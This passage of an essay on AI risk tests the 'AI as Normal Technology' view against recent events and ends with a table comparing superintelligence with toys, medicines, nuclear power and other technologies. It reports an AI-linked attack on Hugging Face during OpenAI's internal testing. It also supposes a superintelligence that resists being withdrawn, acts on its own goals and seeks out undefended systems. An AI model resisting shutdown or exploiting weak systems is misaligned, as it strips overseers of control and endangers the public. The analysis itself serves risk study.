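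AI's abilities grew faster than its economic effects. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. With three colleagues, they criticised Google for not releasing the instructions, code or logs, but accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. This evidence is consistent with their theory, which allows for rapid technical progress, but it weakens the assumption that people will supervise each important step.

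The attack on Hugging Face in July is harder to reconcile with the theory. The harm happened during OpenAI's internal testing, before any customer had adopted the system, so slow adoption offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI might have prevented it by using existing safeguards better. But they also expected companies to have strong commercial reasons to keep AI under control, and OpenAI did not act on the early warnings despite those reasons.

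Resilience, the remedy Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, has also made little progress. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan judged the world's preparations for catastrophic risks to be "on track", but by May 2026 he and Kapoor were describing the American government's efforts on resilience as underwhelming. Resilience may be the better policy against many kinds of misuse, but it protects only the systems that somebody has strengthened. It would also have to work against a superintelligence that was looking for systems nobody had strengthened.

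### The comparisons side by side

The table applies the six test questions to each technology. A dagger (†) marks an answer about superintelligence that experts dispute.

| | Worst case | Can anyone reverse or withdraw it? | Can people learn from failure? | Does it act by itself? | Who holds it? | What can outsiders inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | A few deaths from one product | Mostly, by recall | Yes | No | Almost any household | The whole toy |
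| Nuclear weapons | Perhaps billions of deaths | Not after an explosion | From tests and near misses, but perhaps not from a large war | No | Nine governments | Nuclear material; warheads only by agreement |
| Medicines | Tens of thousands of serious injuries or deaths | Sales, yes; injuries, often not | Yes | No | Companies, pharmacies and patients | The substance, factory and trial results |
| Aircraft | Hundreds of deaths in one accident | Regulators can ground a design | Yes, through investigation | Only within set limits, as with an autopilot | Mainly airlines and armed forces | Design, parts, records and wreckage |
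| Nuclear power | Thousands of deaths and a region evacuated | Operators can shut a reactor, but not recover fallout | Yes, at high cost | No | Power companies and governments | The plant, fuel and risk calculations |
| Pathogens | Tens of millions of deaths or more | Rarely; smallpox is an exception | Yes, if enough people survive | Copies itself but makes no plans | Laboratories, and nature | Laboratories, but not every infection |
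| Electricity | Deadly fires, or blackouts affecting millions | Usually, by cutting the current | Yes | No | Almost everyone | Wiring, appliances and power stations |
| Superintelligence | Human extinction † | Not if copies spread or it resists † | Perhaps only from weaker systems † | Yes, in pursuit of goals † | Nobody yet; perhaps a few developers at first, many later † | Chips and behaviour in tests, but perhaps not its goals † |
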